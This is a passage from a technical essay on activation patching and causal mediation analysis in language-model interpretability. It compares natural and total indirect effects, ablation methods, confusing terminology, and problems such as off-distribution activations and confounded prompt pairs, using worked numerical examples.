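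For attention heads, the new method was nearly as good as the greedy search and far quicker. These results are for choosing 20 percent of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium on Winogender, but the times cover the whole search.

| Method | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Highest individual scores | 0.201 | 2.8 minutes |
| Greedy search | 0.224 | 357 minutes |
| Gradient descent | 0.218 | 1.6 minutes |

The best single head in this model scored 0.189, so searching for a set added fairly little. The choice of method mattered more in Llama-3.2-1B. Adding heads in order of their individual scores lowered the joint score from 0.450 to 0.366, while the joint score of the sets found by gradient descent rose from 0.366 to 2.449 over the same range of set sizes. Yan and colleagues say that their method beats individual ranking for every model and set size, but individual ranking scored higher for the smallest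 set in this comparison.

The results for neurons are much larger and harder to interpret. On the occupation prompts, choosing 15 percent of the neurons in the smallest standard GPT-2 by gradient descent gave a score of 8,655, compared with 141 when neurons were ranked individually. But Vig and colleagues found that changing the occupation word has a total effect of only about 112, so the chosen neurons have a far larger effect than the change of prompt. This is possible because the search keeps neurons that raise the ratio and leaves out those that lower it. Yan and colleagues find that about half of the components raise it and half lower it.

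The score is still the natural indirect effect of that set of neurons. If the rest of the network also switched from "nurse" to "man", the ratio would fall back to its ordinary level. So a high score identifies neurons that could be used to change the model's behavior, but it is a poor measure of how much of the ordinary bias passes through them. Because the outcome is a ratio, the score would grow exponentially as neurons are added if each one added a similar amount to the logit difference. This could explain the exponential growth that Yan and colleagues find surprising.

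### One name for several quantities

The name "natural indirect effect" was already used inconsistently, and papers on language models have added to the confusion. Vig and colleagues use it for Pearl's quantity. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, use it for the total indirect effect. They studied whether models notice that "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, while "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" may describe something the two did only together. They chose the total indirect effect so that the direct and indirect effects would always add up to the total effect, and they note that Vig and colleagues had measured Pearl's quantity instead. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also use the name for the total indirect effect, arguing that noising is now more common, and call Pearl's quantity "pure".

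The labels "noising" and "denoising" don't determine which indirect effect is measured either, because that also depends on which prompt is the reference. Vig and colleagues patched activations from an altered prompt into the original one, which most researchers would now call noising. Their formula gives Pearl's natural indirect effect because they took the original prompt as the reference. Noising gives the total indirect effect only if the corrupted prompt is the reference.

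The term "causal tracing" is also used inconsistently. Some researchers use it only for Meng and colleagues' method with noise, and others use it for denoising in general, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using it. Yan and colleagues apply it to patching in the noising direction. They also describe the change to the mediators as the treatment, but then the resulting change in the output would be a total effect of the patch, not an indirect effect. The formulas make sense only if the treatment is the change of prompt.

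It is therefore safer to check which prompt the model was running on, where the patched value came from, and which outcome was subtracted from which than to rely on the names. Even the order of subtraction can be unclear. The survey by Mueller and colleagues defines the indirect effect as the normal outcome minus the patched one, but the caption to its diagram reverses the order. Its definition also allows the patched value to be an average over many prompts or a constant such as zero. Neither is generally the value that the mediator would have under x or x*, so the result may not be a natural or total indirect effect.

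## Which effect does each kind of ablation estimate?

Ablation means overwriting an activation to see how the model's output changes. Researchers may patch in a value from a second prompt, or use zeros, averages, values from random prompts or values from noisy inputs. Each method compares the normal run with a different alternative, so each measures a different effect, although researchers often treat them as interchangeable ways to measure a component's importance.

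### One neuron, five answers

Suppose again that a model completes "Kyoto is in the country of", and that the outcome is the logit for "Japan" minus the logit for "China". The mediator M is a single neuron. Its value is 6 for every Japanese city and 2 for every Chinese one, and the dataset contains equal numbers of each. Two units in the next layer read M:

- The first adds M − 3 to the logit difference if M is above 3, and otherwise adds nothing.
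- The second subtracts 5 × (1 − M) if M is below 1, and otherwise subtracts nothing. M is never below 1 on an ordinary prompt, so this unit is normally silent.

The rest of the model adds 1 for a Japanese city and subtracts 1 for a Chinese one. The logit difference is 1 + 3 = 4 for Kyoto and −1 + 0 = −1 for Beijing, so the total effect is 5. We then keep the Kyoto prompt and overwrite M. For the last row, suppose adding noise to the embedding of "Kyoto" makes M equal to 3, 5 or 7 with equal probability.

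| Source of the new value | New value | Logit difference | Drop | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired prompt (Beijing) | 2 | 1 | 3 | Total indirect effect of changing the city |
| Zero | 0 | −4 | 8 | Effect of forcing M to 0 |
| Average over the dataset | 4 | 2 | 2 | Effect of forcing M to 4 |
| Random prompt | 2 or 6 | 1 or 4 | 1.5 on average | Close to an interventional effect |
| Noisy version of the prompt | 3, 5 or 7 | 1, 3 or 5 | 1 on average | Total indirect effect of adding the noise |

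Interaction between the two paths can't explain these differences, because the output is the sum of M's contribution and that of the rest of the model. The natural and total indirect effects of changing the city are both 3.

### Values from a paired prompt

With a paired prompt, the new value is M(x*), so noising gives the total indirect effect of changing the prompt, and denoising gives the natural indirect effect. The main argument for this method is that researchers can choose which difference between the prompts to study. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian translation shows where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it processes the landmark.

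The drawback is that someone has to devise the prompt pairs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that this takes ingenuity for each new task and may be impossible for some. They also object that M(x*) still carries information about the original prompt, since the two prompts share most of their words. This is a problem if the goal is to remove all the information in M, but a natural effect requires M(x*) to keep whatever the change of treatment doesn't affect.

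Mueller and colleagues describe paired prompts as having high precision and low recall, because they find components that respond to the chosen contrast but miss others that the task needs. Replacing activations with zeros or averages has low precision, because it also finds components that aren't specific to the task. For example, ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" might make a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are" after that word, but it would reveal little about how the model handles grammar in general.

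### Zeros and other constants

Setting M to zero holds it fixed, as in a controlled direct effect. But a controlled direct effect compares two treatments, while the usual experiment compares one prompt with itself:

drop = Y(x) − Y(x, 0)

To get the controlled direct effect, we would have to set the neuron to zero for both prompts. The logit difference would be −4 for Kyoto and −6 for Beijing, so the controlled direct effect is 2. Holding M at 4 for both prompts also gives 2, because there is no interaction. The drop of 8 is larger than the total effect, and it is neither a direct nor an indirect effect of changing the city. Five of the eight points come from the second unit, which has no effect in ordinary runs.

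There is no reason to think zero is a neutral value for an activation, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges even though it uses zeros. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, add that when an activation is rarely zero, setting it to zero can send a strong signal to later components. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a model cut down to the parts needed for one task had to keep more of its parts when the rest were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages.

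The best defense of zero ablation is that it removes a head's entire output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, divides that output into its average and its variation around the average. Replacing the output with its average removes only the variation, while replacing it with zero removes both. The study therefore treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the head, as tested by complete removal. This claim is reasonable, but it is narrower than the claim that the head carries information about the task.

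Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) give an example of the difference in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They used a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it supplies only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so patching the connection from another prompt changes nothing, while setting it to zero destroys the information. Whether the connection belongs to the mechanism depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. Three search algorithms that patched from other prompts had seemed to make mistakes on this model because researchers had scored them against the connections needed under zero ablation. All three were perfect when they were adjusted to patch connections instead of whole components and scored against the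 connections needed under their own kind of ablation.

### Averages

Replacing M with its average also sets it to a constant, which in the example is 4, a value no prompt produces. Li, Davies and Nadeau defend the average as the best general estimate of M for a later component that doesn't receive M's real value. But the best estimate of M needn't give the best estimate of M's contribution. In the example, M adds 3 or 0 to the logit difference, 1.5 on average, while a value of 4 adds only 1.

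The result also depends on which prompts we average over. If we averaged only over Chinese cities, the new value would be 2 and the drop would be 3, as with the paired prompt. An average over corrupted prompts can therefore come close to a natural effect if M hardly varies among them.

Li and Janson propose choosing the constant that does the least damage. They argue that ablation can hurt a model by deleting information or by "spoofing", inserting misleading information. No constant carries information about the prompt, so if one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. In the example, the best constant is 4.5, which gives an average squared error in the logit difference of 2.25, compared with 2.5 for the average, 4.5 for random values and 44.5 for zero.

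They tested this on indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and Mary gave an apple to" with "John". For the median component, using the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as using zero, 33 percent as much as using the average and 18 percent as much as using random values. This suggests that much of a typical ablation score doesn't come from missing information. Ablating with the best constant measures how well the model could do the task without information from M, but this still isn't mediation, which is how much of the effect of a change in the prompt passes through M.

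### Values from random prompts

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, consider random prompts the most principled source, because every inserted value is one the model really produces. Researchers can also control what varies by choosing which prompts to draw from. Mueller and colleagues call this method a special case of using an average, with a sample of one. That is true of a single draw, but researchers normally repeat the draw and average the effects, which is different from averaging the activations. In the example, the results are 1.5 and 2, respectively.

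The two methods agree when later layers respond linearly to M. This may be why the choice made little difference in *Successor Heads* (2023), which studied attention heads that produce the next item in a sequence, such as Tuesday after Monday. The total effect for such sequences, measured by how much a head reduces the model's errors, was 27 percent with averages and 30 percent with random values. Most of this effect reached the output without passing through later components.

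Replacing M with random values estimates something close to an interventional effect, which draws the mediator at random from its distribution under x*, but the two differ in two ways. First, the usual ablation draws from all prompts, so half of the draws in the example come from other Japanese cities and change nothing. Drawing only from Chinese cities would give a drop of 3. Second, the ablation compares a random draw with the intact run, whereas an interventional indirect effect compares two random draws. The drop from ablation therefore includes any damage from separating M from its prompt, as when patients received aspirin without regard to their headaches.

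We could reduce that damage by drawing only from prompts with the same sentence structure, but this would also change which effect we estimate. *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (2026), which applies interventional effects in medicine, notes that such effects are defined relative to the covariates used in the draw.

The name "resample ablation" refers to two different procedures. Li and Janson, like McGrath and colleagues, use it for patching from random prompts, which gives the drop of 1.5. Heimersheim and Nanda use it for patching from a chosen corrupted prompt, which gives the drop of 3.

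### Values from noisy inputs

Noise in the input sets its own reference value, so the result is a natural or total indirect effect of adding noise, not of changing the city. A drop of 1 in the example shows how far the noise disturbs M, and little about how M distinguishes Japan from China. (If researchers add the noise directly to M instead, the new value need not correspond to any input, and the result isn't a natural effect at all.)

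Noise has the advantage of working on any prompt without a partner prompt. Zhang and Nanda accept it when no similar words of the right length exist. But the results depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves almost no effect to trace.

Results on indirect object identification give some support to Zhang and Nanda's suspicion that noise disrupts the model. In this task, attention heads called Name Movers copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads put 58 percent of their attention on that name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name with the other one, the heads worked as before but with the names switched. Adding noise instead made the heads divide their attention between the two names, with 26 percent on one and 21 percent on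 the other.

They then restored the heads that reduce the Name Movers' attention to the wrong name. This recovered the whole logit difference after replacement but only 49 percent of it after noise. They call this evidence tentative.

### How much results have changed

The best-known explanation of indirect object identification is a circuit, a set of components that supposedly does the task. Its discoverers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages and found that the model kept 87 percent of its logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied the replacement values, the token positions, and whether they ablated whole components or the connections between them. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below zero to above 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave substantially higher scores than averaging the logit differences first.

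Zhang and Nanda base their warning that probabilities can hide harmful components partly on this task, in which two heads in GPT-2 small make the right name less likely. In their corrupted runs, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, and they missed one of the two heads when they measured effects by probability. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both. They found both heads in each case when they used the logit difference instead.

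Another advantage of the logit difference here is that heads that raise the scores of all names equally don't affect it. This is a drawback for someone who wants to know why the model produces a name in the first place.

### Activations the model never produces

A patched activation can be abnormal even if every number in it came from a real run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations of two numbers whose normal values fill a disk. If the radius is 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center. They prove that enough patching of separate numbers will produce an activation outside the normal range unless that range is a box lined up with the axes.

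Even with paired prompts, patching may create a run that no input produces, because it combines M(x*), a normal value, with the rest of the Kyoto prompt. Natural effects are defined by such combinations, so the measurement is still correct, but it may not explain what happens in ordinary runs.

Grant and colleagues measured the problem in three common methods, and all three moved activations further from their usual distribution than ordinary variation would. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong. A departure is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later layers, but it is misleading if it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive, as zero ablation does in the Kyoto example.

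They construct a small network in which this happens. The network assigns an input to class A if its score is positive. Two class-A activations score 0.25 and 0.5, and two class-B activations score 0. Adding the difference between the class averages to the class-B activations raises their scores to 0.5 and 0.25. The entire score of 0.5 comes from a unit that is inactive for all four normal activations, even though the patch seems to have captured what separates the classes.

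Moving the patched activations to the nearest mixture of the two class-A activations returns the score to zero. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the effect was an artifact, but the evidence seems weaker than they suggest. The nearest mixture is the average of the two activations, and the network doesn't assign it to class A either. If anything, the example shows that an average can behave unlike every activation that went into it.

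A patch can also look harmless on one set of prompts and change the answer on another, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing it in several contexts. For methods that learn which part of an activation to patch, they add a training penalty for patched activations that differ from normal ones. In a seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced these differences without lowering accuracy. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) argues that the penalty doesn't single out the harmful differences. It tests ways of detecting those in a real model with added pathways that do nothing on the benchmark prompts. Because the researchers added the pathways themselves, they know which patches are misleading.

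*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' responses, is meant to flag them. It measures how far a patched activation is from the average, relative to normal variation, and flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs. Both rules look doubtful. If activations follow the bell-shaped distribution that the library uses, a normal activation with 768 numbers is typically at a distance of about 28, so the first rule would flag nearly everything. The second rule could mislead because a large effect may be real and a small one may become large in another context.

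### What to report

A paper should give the formula for the two outcomes it subtracts and the source of the replacement value, because names can mislead here too. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of gender bias, calls its patching results "controlled" because it forces the activation to change, and contrasts them with a "natural" indirect effect near zero. But both formulas compare Y(x) with Y(x, M(x*)), so both define the total indirect effect. The two results must differ because of how the study obtained M(x*) or estimated the outcomes.

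Readers also need to know the outcome measure, the order of averaging, and whether later components could respond to the patch. If the replacement is an average or a random draw, they need to know which prompts it came from and how many. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) compares letting a later head respond with holding it at its clean output, and likens the effect with the later head held to a controlled direct effect. This is right for a single prompt, but averaging over prompts, with the later head held at each prompt's own clean output, gives a natural direct effect of changing the earlier head.

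Kadu and colleagues also recommend recording the patched activations and comparing methods over the same range of values. In their own experiments, patches at one site went beyond the values from either prompt, while patches at two sites together did not. With these unequal ranges, in 105 of 185 runs, patching both sites seemed worse than patching one at testing some possible explanation of the model's behavior. When the ranges matched, this happened in only 9 runs.

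*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows how to report whether patched activations are normal, by comparing their direction and length with the natural variation across 3,000 trials. The lengths were within the usual range. The study reports directional similarities above 0.99, but the middle 90 percent of natural similarities started at 0.997, so that figure alone doesn't show that the patched activations were normal. Its other argument is stronger. Patches at several positions disturbed the activations by similar amounts, but only those at one position had the effect in question, which general disruption would not explain.

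## Why do natural effects suit a model that can be rerun?

Patching from a paired prompt measures a natural or total indirect effect, but that doesn't show that these are the right effects to measure. In studies of people, the main argument against natural effects is that estimating them requires assumptions no trial can test. Researchers with full access to a language model don't need most of those assumptions, because they can run the model on one prompt while setting a component to the value it takes on the other. Nobody can observe the equivalent outcome in a patient.

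### Running the missing experiment

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, discuss a study of attitudes to immigration in which participants read a news story about an immigrant. The researchers randomized the immigrant's ethnicity and the story's tone. They suspected that a negative story about a Latino man (X) makes readers anxious (M), which makes them oppose immigration (Y). Randomizing the story shows whether it changes opinions, but not what readers of one story would have thought if they had been only as anxious as the other story would have made them.

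A crossover design, the two-round experiment described earlier, could in principle show this if researchers could hold each participant's anxiety at its first-round level during the second story. The first round must not affect the second, and according to Imai and colleagues, whatever holds the anxiety in place must not change opinions in any other way. Both conditions are doubtful here. Participants remember the first story, and nobody can set a person's anxiety to an exact level. Imai (2011), in *Causal Mechanisms*, suggests nudging it with autobiographical writing tasks, which is informative only about people whose anxiety responds. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) considers a crossover design for surveys and suggests interviewing people again weeks later, which costs more.

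Both conditions hold almost by construction in a language model. Nothing carries over from one run to the next if the researcher starts each one afresh, and overwriting an activation can affect the output only through that activation. Vig and colleagues therefore say they don't face the "fundamental problem of causal inference", which is that we never see the same unit both treated and untreated. They can produce the model's output under any intervention they choose.

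Robins and Greenland showed that a crossover trial of the treatment alone can't separate direct from indirect effects, and neither can running a network on both prompts. In one network, the neuron's value is 6 for Kyoto and 2 for Beijing, and the logit differences are 4 and −1. A second network could produce the same four numbers without using the neuron at all. To tell them apart, we have to run the Kyoto prompt with the neuron set to 2. The logit difference is then 1 in the first network and still 4 in the second, so the total indirect effects are 3 and 0, respectively.

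Collecting more text wouldn't replace that run, because the mediation formula requires the average output for Kyoto prompts on which the neuron happens to be 2, and no such prompts exist.

### Which assumptions are no longer needed

The researcher chooses the prompts and runs the model on both, so no hidden cause can affect which prompt the model receives the way diet affected who took the enzyme drug.

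The mediator and outcome are still confounded, but this doesn't stop us from calculating natural effects. In Pearl's equations, u and v stand for everything else that affects the mediator and the outcome, and he needs them to be independent. In a language model, both consist of the rest of the prompt, so they are usually far from independent. (*The Hydra Effect* likewise treats the input as the counterpart of these background variables.) But the rest of the prompt is the same in every run of a pair. We calculate each unit's effect before averaging, so we don't need cross-world independence to combine results from different units.

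The same reasoning resolves the recanting witness problem, which would otherwise affect almost every mediator in a transformer. Suppose M is the output of an attention head in layer 10, and L is the residual stream after layer 9. The prompt affects L, and L affects the output both through the head and by paths that bypass it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that every mediator has such a bypass. We couldn't calculate Y(x, L(x), M(x*, L(x*))) for patients because we didn't know whether the same people would have headaches with and without the drug, but we can calculate it for a model because we record L in both runs.

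The computation also has to give the same result each time. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, divides the production of each token into two steps. The model first calculates a probability for every possible token, which is deterministic, and then a sampling procedure picks one. Patching experiments that measure a probability or a logit difference stop after the first step, so they involve no sampling. If the outcome is a longer text, researchers can set the temperature to zero, which reduces the randomness in the choice of token. Beckers says this makes the model deterministic "at least approximately". Researchers can check for this by copying an activation back into the run it came from, which should change nothing.

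Under these conditions, researchers can calculate Y(x, M(x*)) directly instead of inferring it from other quantities. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They place patching on the second level of Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactuals, and say that counterfactual claims about a particular prompt "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

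These doubts seem too pessimistic when the claim is about a specified activation. Suppose a model complied with a harmful request, and we ask whether it would have refused if one activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues define the counterfactual output as the one that would have followed if only that activation had changed and all external factors had stayed the same. In a deterministic model with known weights, we can get this output by rerunning the prompt with the new value. Their doubts are better founded when we ask whether the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful, because nobody knows exactly which change to the activations would amount to recognizing it.

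### What the alternatives would add

Many alternatives to natural effects exist because some form of confounding makes natural effects impossible to estimate. When we can compute natural effects directly, we no longer need the alternatives for this reason, and we should choose between measures based on the question we want to answer.

The population intervention indirect effect and Peña's indirect effect both depend on how often each prompt occurs. In the earlier patching example, replacing Beijing with Kyoto had a natural indirect effect of 0.10 on the probability of "Japan" and a total indirect effect of 0.46. The other two measures would have the following values.

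| Share of prompts that name Kyoto | Population intervention indirect effect | Peña's indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.046 | 0.136 |
| 50 percent | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 90 percent | 0.414 | 0.424 |

The model is the same in every row. In most patching experiments, researchers include each prompt of a pair once, so the 50 percent share comes from their dataset design. Peña's measure also averages over two reference values even though a clean and a corrupted prompt already supply one, and he accepts that natural effects are informative in that case. The average of 0.28 would hide the difference between denoising and noising.

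How often a kind of prompt occurs does matter to someone who runs a model for the public. Suppose 2 percent of requests mention a certain demographic group, and the mention raises the refusal rate for those requests by 10 percentage points through one component. The population intervention indirect effect is then 0.2 points, which is how much the overall refusal rate would fall if the mention did not affect that component. Peña's average could suit a pair such as "he" and "she", where neither word is the obvious reference.

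A company might also have stored activations and outputs from past conversations that it can't rerun, perhaps because it deleted the text. It would then have to infer effects from records, like an epidemiologist. Measures that tolerate a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome would often fail here too, because they require that the hidden cause not affect the mediator, and most activations depend on much of the prompt.

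Yan and colleagues cite Pearl and adopt causal mediation analysis as "a principled approach" to tracing what a change in a component does, but they don't make this case for natural effects, compare the method with other measures, or discuss confounding. Vig and colleagues come closer to making the case. They say that measuring natural effects is crucial for studying the role of internal components, and contrast their work with an earlier study that used only total and controlled direct effects. Studying internal components is a good reason to use natural effects, since there is no controlled indirect effect.

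### A gender label that carries an occupation with it

The researcher controls the prompt, but may not control the concept that the prompt is meant to vary. Suppose someone wants to know how a person's gender affects a model's guess about where that person works. They collect sentences about nurses and engineers and label each with the person's gender, X. M is one neuron, and Y is the logit for "hospital" minus the logit for "office". The model behaves as follows.

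| Person in the sentence | M | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 5 | 7 |
| Male nurse | 4 | 6 |
| Female engineer | 1 | 1 |
| Male engineer | 0 | 0 |

Changing only the gender from male to female adds 1 to M and 1 to Y, and the whole effect on Y passes through the neuron. But in the collected text, 80 percent of the women are nurses and 80 percent of the men are engineers. The researcher pairs women's sentences with men's at random, uses the man's sentence as the reference, and patches the neuron between them.

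| Effect | Random pairs | Pairs that differ only in gender |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.8 − 1.2 = 4.6 | 1 |
| Natural indirect | 4.6 − 1.2 = 3.4 | 1 |
| Natural direct | 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2 | 0 |

Every run behind the middle column is exact, and the results are correct as effects of replacing one sentence with another. But they are badly wrong as effects of gender, because most of the change comes from occupation. The population intervention indirect effect and Peña's measure wouldn't fix this, since occupation also affects the neuron.

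The remedy here is to compare nurses with nurses and engineers with engineers, or to write new pairs such as "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse". With ordinary prose, researchers can be less sure that nothing else differs. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) explains that isolating the effect of one aspect of a text requires modeling the rest of its language, and that omissions from that model can bias the estimate. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) proposes having a language model rewrite the text to create the missing comparison. This helps if the rewriting changes only what the researcher asked for, which somebody has to check. If two concepts always change together in the data, as sentiment and topic do in an example from Joshi and colleagues, a method that learns from those changes can't separate them.

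The problem affects published work too. When Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man", they removed the occupation as well as stating a gender. The total effect therefore reflects both the usual use of "he" for a man and the loss of the stereotype about nurses. Their other treatment, changing "she" to "he", left the occupations in the sentence and is easier to interpret.

### Choosing prompts by their results

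Researchers often keep only the prompts on which a model shows the behavior they want to explain. Meng and colleagues used facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and Vig and colleagues ran some of their experiments on examples filtered by total effect. Such a filter can change the average result considerably, though it doesn't make the result for any single prompt wrong.

Suppose the indirect effect is 2 on every prompt. The direct effect is also 2 on half of the prompts, so the total effect there is 4. On the other half it is −2, so the total is zero. The indirect and total effects then both average 2 over all the prompts. If we drop the prompts with no total effect, the average total rises to 4 and the indirect effect is only half of it, because we have removed the cases where the direct and indirect effects cancel out, as they might for the birth-control pill.

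Results may not carry over to new prompts either. A component that matters for "Kyoto is in the country of" may matter less when the question is worded differently. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a problem of transportability, which concerns when a causal effect found in one setting holds in another. They mention model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals, and roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, often because a paper generalized from one set of prompts or called a component "the" circuit for a behavior. They judged the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the count is better evidence of how papers are worded than of how many findings are wrong.

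### Sampled reasoning and closed models

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a researcher might treat one step of that reasoning as the mediator. Comparing transcripts with and without the step reintroduces confounding, because earlier steps may affect both whether the model takes this one and whether its answer is right. Inserting or deleting the step by hand avoids this. But the earlier steps also depend on the prompt, which makes them recanting witnesses, so if the model samples its tokens, rerunning it is no longer enough to determine the natural effects.

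Suppose we reuse the figures from the headache example, replacing headaches with early slips in the reasoning, aspirin with checking the work, and recoveries with right answers. Suppose also that the model checked its work under prompt x only when it would have done so under prompt x*. Then 46 percent of its answers would be right if the same runs contain slips under both prompts, 34 percent if the runs with slips under one prompt are the ones without slips under the other, and 40 percent if slips under the two prompts are unrelated.

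There was a fact about which patients would get headaches, even though no trial could reveal it, but with sampled text the answer depends on how we match runs under x with runs under x*. Reusing the same random numbers is one way to match them. Beckers explains that different ways of turning random numbers into tokens can produce the same probabilities but very different counterfactuals, so the result could depend on something as irrelevant as the order in which the software lists the vocabulary. He prefers to treat sampling as truly random, which makes a fresh run on the other prompt a legitimate counterfactual. Applied here, this gives 40 percent, the same figure that an interventional effect would use, so natural effects then have little advantage over interventional ones.

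Sampling also limits what we can learn from a model's outputs alone. In one of Beckers's examples, a model has two possible prompts and two possible answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it answers yes 30 percent of the time to the first prompt and 50 percent of the time to the second. If it says yes to the first prompt on one occasion, these percentages can't tell us whether it would have said yes to the second with the same random number. Every random number that produces a yes to the first prompt might also produce a yes to the second, or none might. The average effect of changing the prompt is 20 points in either case.

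Outsiders can use a closed model but not inspect it, so they can't measure even average natural effects through an activation. They can change the prompt and measure the total effect, but they can't set or observe the mediator M. In Robins and Greenland's crossover trial, investigators can't set the mediator either, but they can observe it.

Researchers can't easily rerun a model's training. The direct way to test whether a model gives an answer because certain words often occurred together in its training text is to retrain it on altered text, which is expensive for a large model. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) uses observational data instead. The paper calls unobserved confounding its "Achilles heel", because its estimates assume that every variable affecting both treatment and outcome has been observed. Statisticians developed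 the alternatives to natural effects for this kind of problem.

### Are the variables well defined?

Even with full access and no sampling, we still have to decide what X and M mean. We could change the "gender" of a prompt by replacing "she" with "he", "Mary" with "John", or "nurse" with "man". These edits are all precise, but they may have different effects. Consistency fails here in the same way as it does when a teacher forces students to do homework.

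The choice of mediator is just as open. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two neurons, a and b, which are both 0 under x* and both 2 under x. The total effect is 4, and patching a alone gives an indirect effect of 2. We could also describe the same activations by their sum, a + b, and their difference, a − b. Patching the sum while leaving the difference alone gives 4, and patching the difference alone gives 0. So two variables each carry half of the effect under one description, and a single variable carries all of it under the other. We can't tell from patching experiments on this pair of prompts which description uses the model's own concepts. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues argue that when a method searches for meaningful directions in activation space, a mixture of those directions can fit equally well unless the data or the method imposes further constraints.

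This objection is correct, but it doesn't make patching results arbitrary. If copying a head's output from the Kyoto run into the Beijing run raises the logit difference by 2, it does so whatever we call the head. The objection applies to the further claim that the head represents countries. An engineer who wants to change the model's behavior on a fixed set of prompts may not need that claim.

Predicting behavior on new prompts usually requires knowing what an activation represents. Mueller and colleagues predict that a model will refuse more reliably if it represents toxicity itself. To rely on that prediction, we need evidence that the activation labeled "toxicity" does represent toxicity. It should respond to toxic requests that mention no demographic group, but not to harmless requests that mention one. People have to decide which requests are toxic and which are harmless, and others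 can dispute those decisions if researchers publish the lists of requests along with their code.

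## What does a patching score leave mixed together?

A patching score may not equal a component's own contribution to the output, even when the prompts, mediator and outcome are fixed and the model is deterministic, so that the score is exact. Overwriting one attention head changes part of the input to later layers, and the effect of that change depends on the rest of the input.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this dependence in transformers as the mediated interaction, which is the total indirect effect (from noising) minus the natural indirect effect (from denoising). They call the natural indirect effect the "pure" indirect effect.

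### The path around every component

Let h be what a head adds to the residual stream for the clean prompt, and h* what it adds for the corrupted one. Let r and r* be everything else in the stream at that point, including what the other heads in the same layer add. The later layers receive only the sum, so the outcome is a function F of that sum.

| Run | What the later layers receive | Outcome |
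|---|---|---|
| Clean | r + h | Y(x) |
| Corrupted | r* + h* | Y(x*) |
| Denoising | r* + h | Y(x*, M(x)) |
| Noising | r + h* | Y(x, M(x*)) |

The two indirect effects are therefore

total indirect effect = F(r + h) − F(r + h*)

natural indirect effect = F(r* + h) − F(r* + h*)

The head's output changes from h* to h in both, but the rest of the stream differs. Subtracting the second from the first gives the mediated interaction:

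interaction = F(r + h) − F(r + h*) − F(r* + h) + F(r* + h*)

Every layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so there is always a path around the head. Patching the head doesn't change the information that bypassed it, and later layers process that information together with the patched output.

The interaction disappears if the later layers act additively. If F(z) = c + wz, for example, both indirect effects equal w(h − h*), whatever the rest of the stream contains. But suppose F squares its input, and the change of prompt raises h from 0 to 2 and r from 0 to 3. The head's effect is then 2² − 0² = 4 with r at 0 and 5² − 3² = 16 with r at 3, so the interaction is 12. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for single numbers, the interaction always equals the change in h, times the change in r, times the average second derivative of F between the four runs. Here that is 2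 × 3 × 2 = 12. For vectors, a matrix of second derivatives replaces the last factor.

Real transformers have many sources of nonlinearity, including the attention weights, the feed-forward layers and the normalization between them. Measuring probabilities instead of logits adds another at the end.

### How far the two effects disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. These are the results for GPT-2 small.

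| Task | What changes in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | A noun switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | The word for a person | 0.603 |
| Naming a later year | The last two digits of the starting year | 0.513 |
| Indirect object identification | Unrelated names replace all the names | 0.509 |

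For the last task, the correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. For naming a later year, it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

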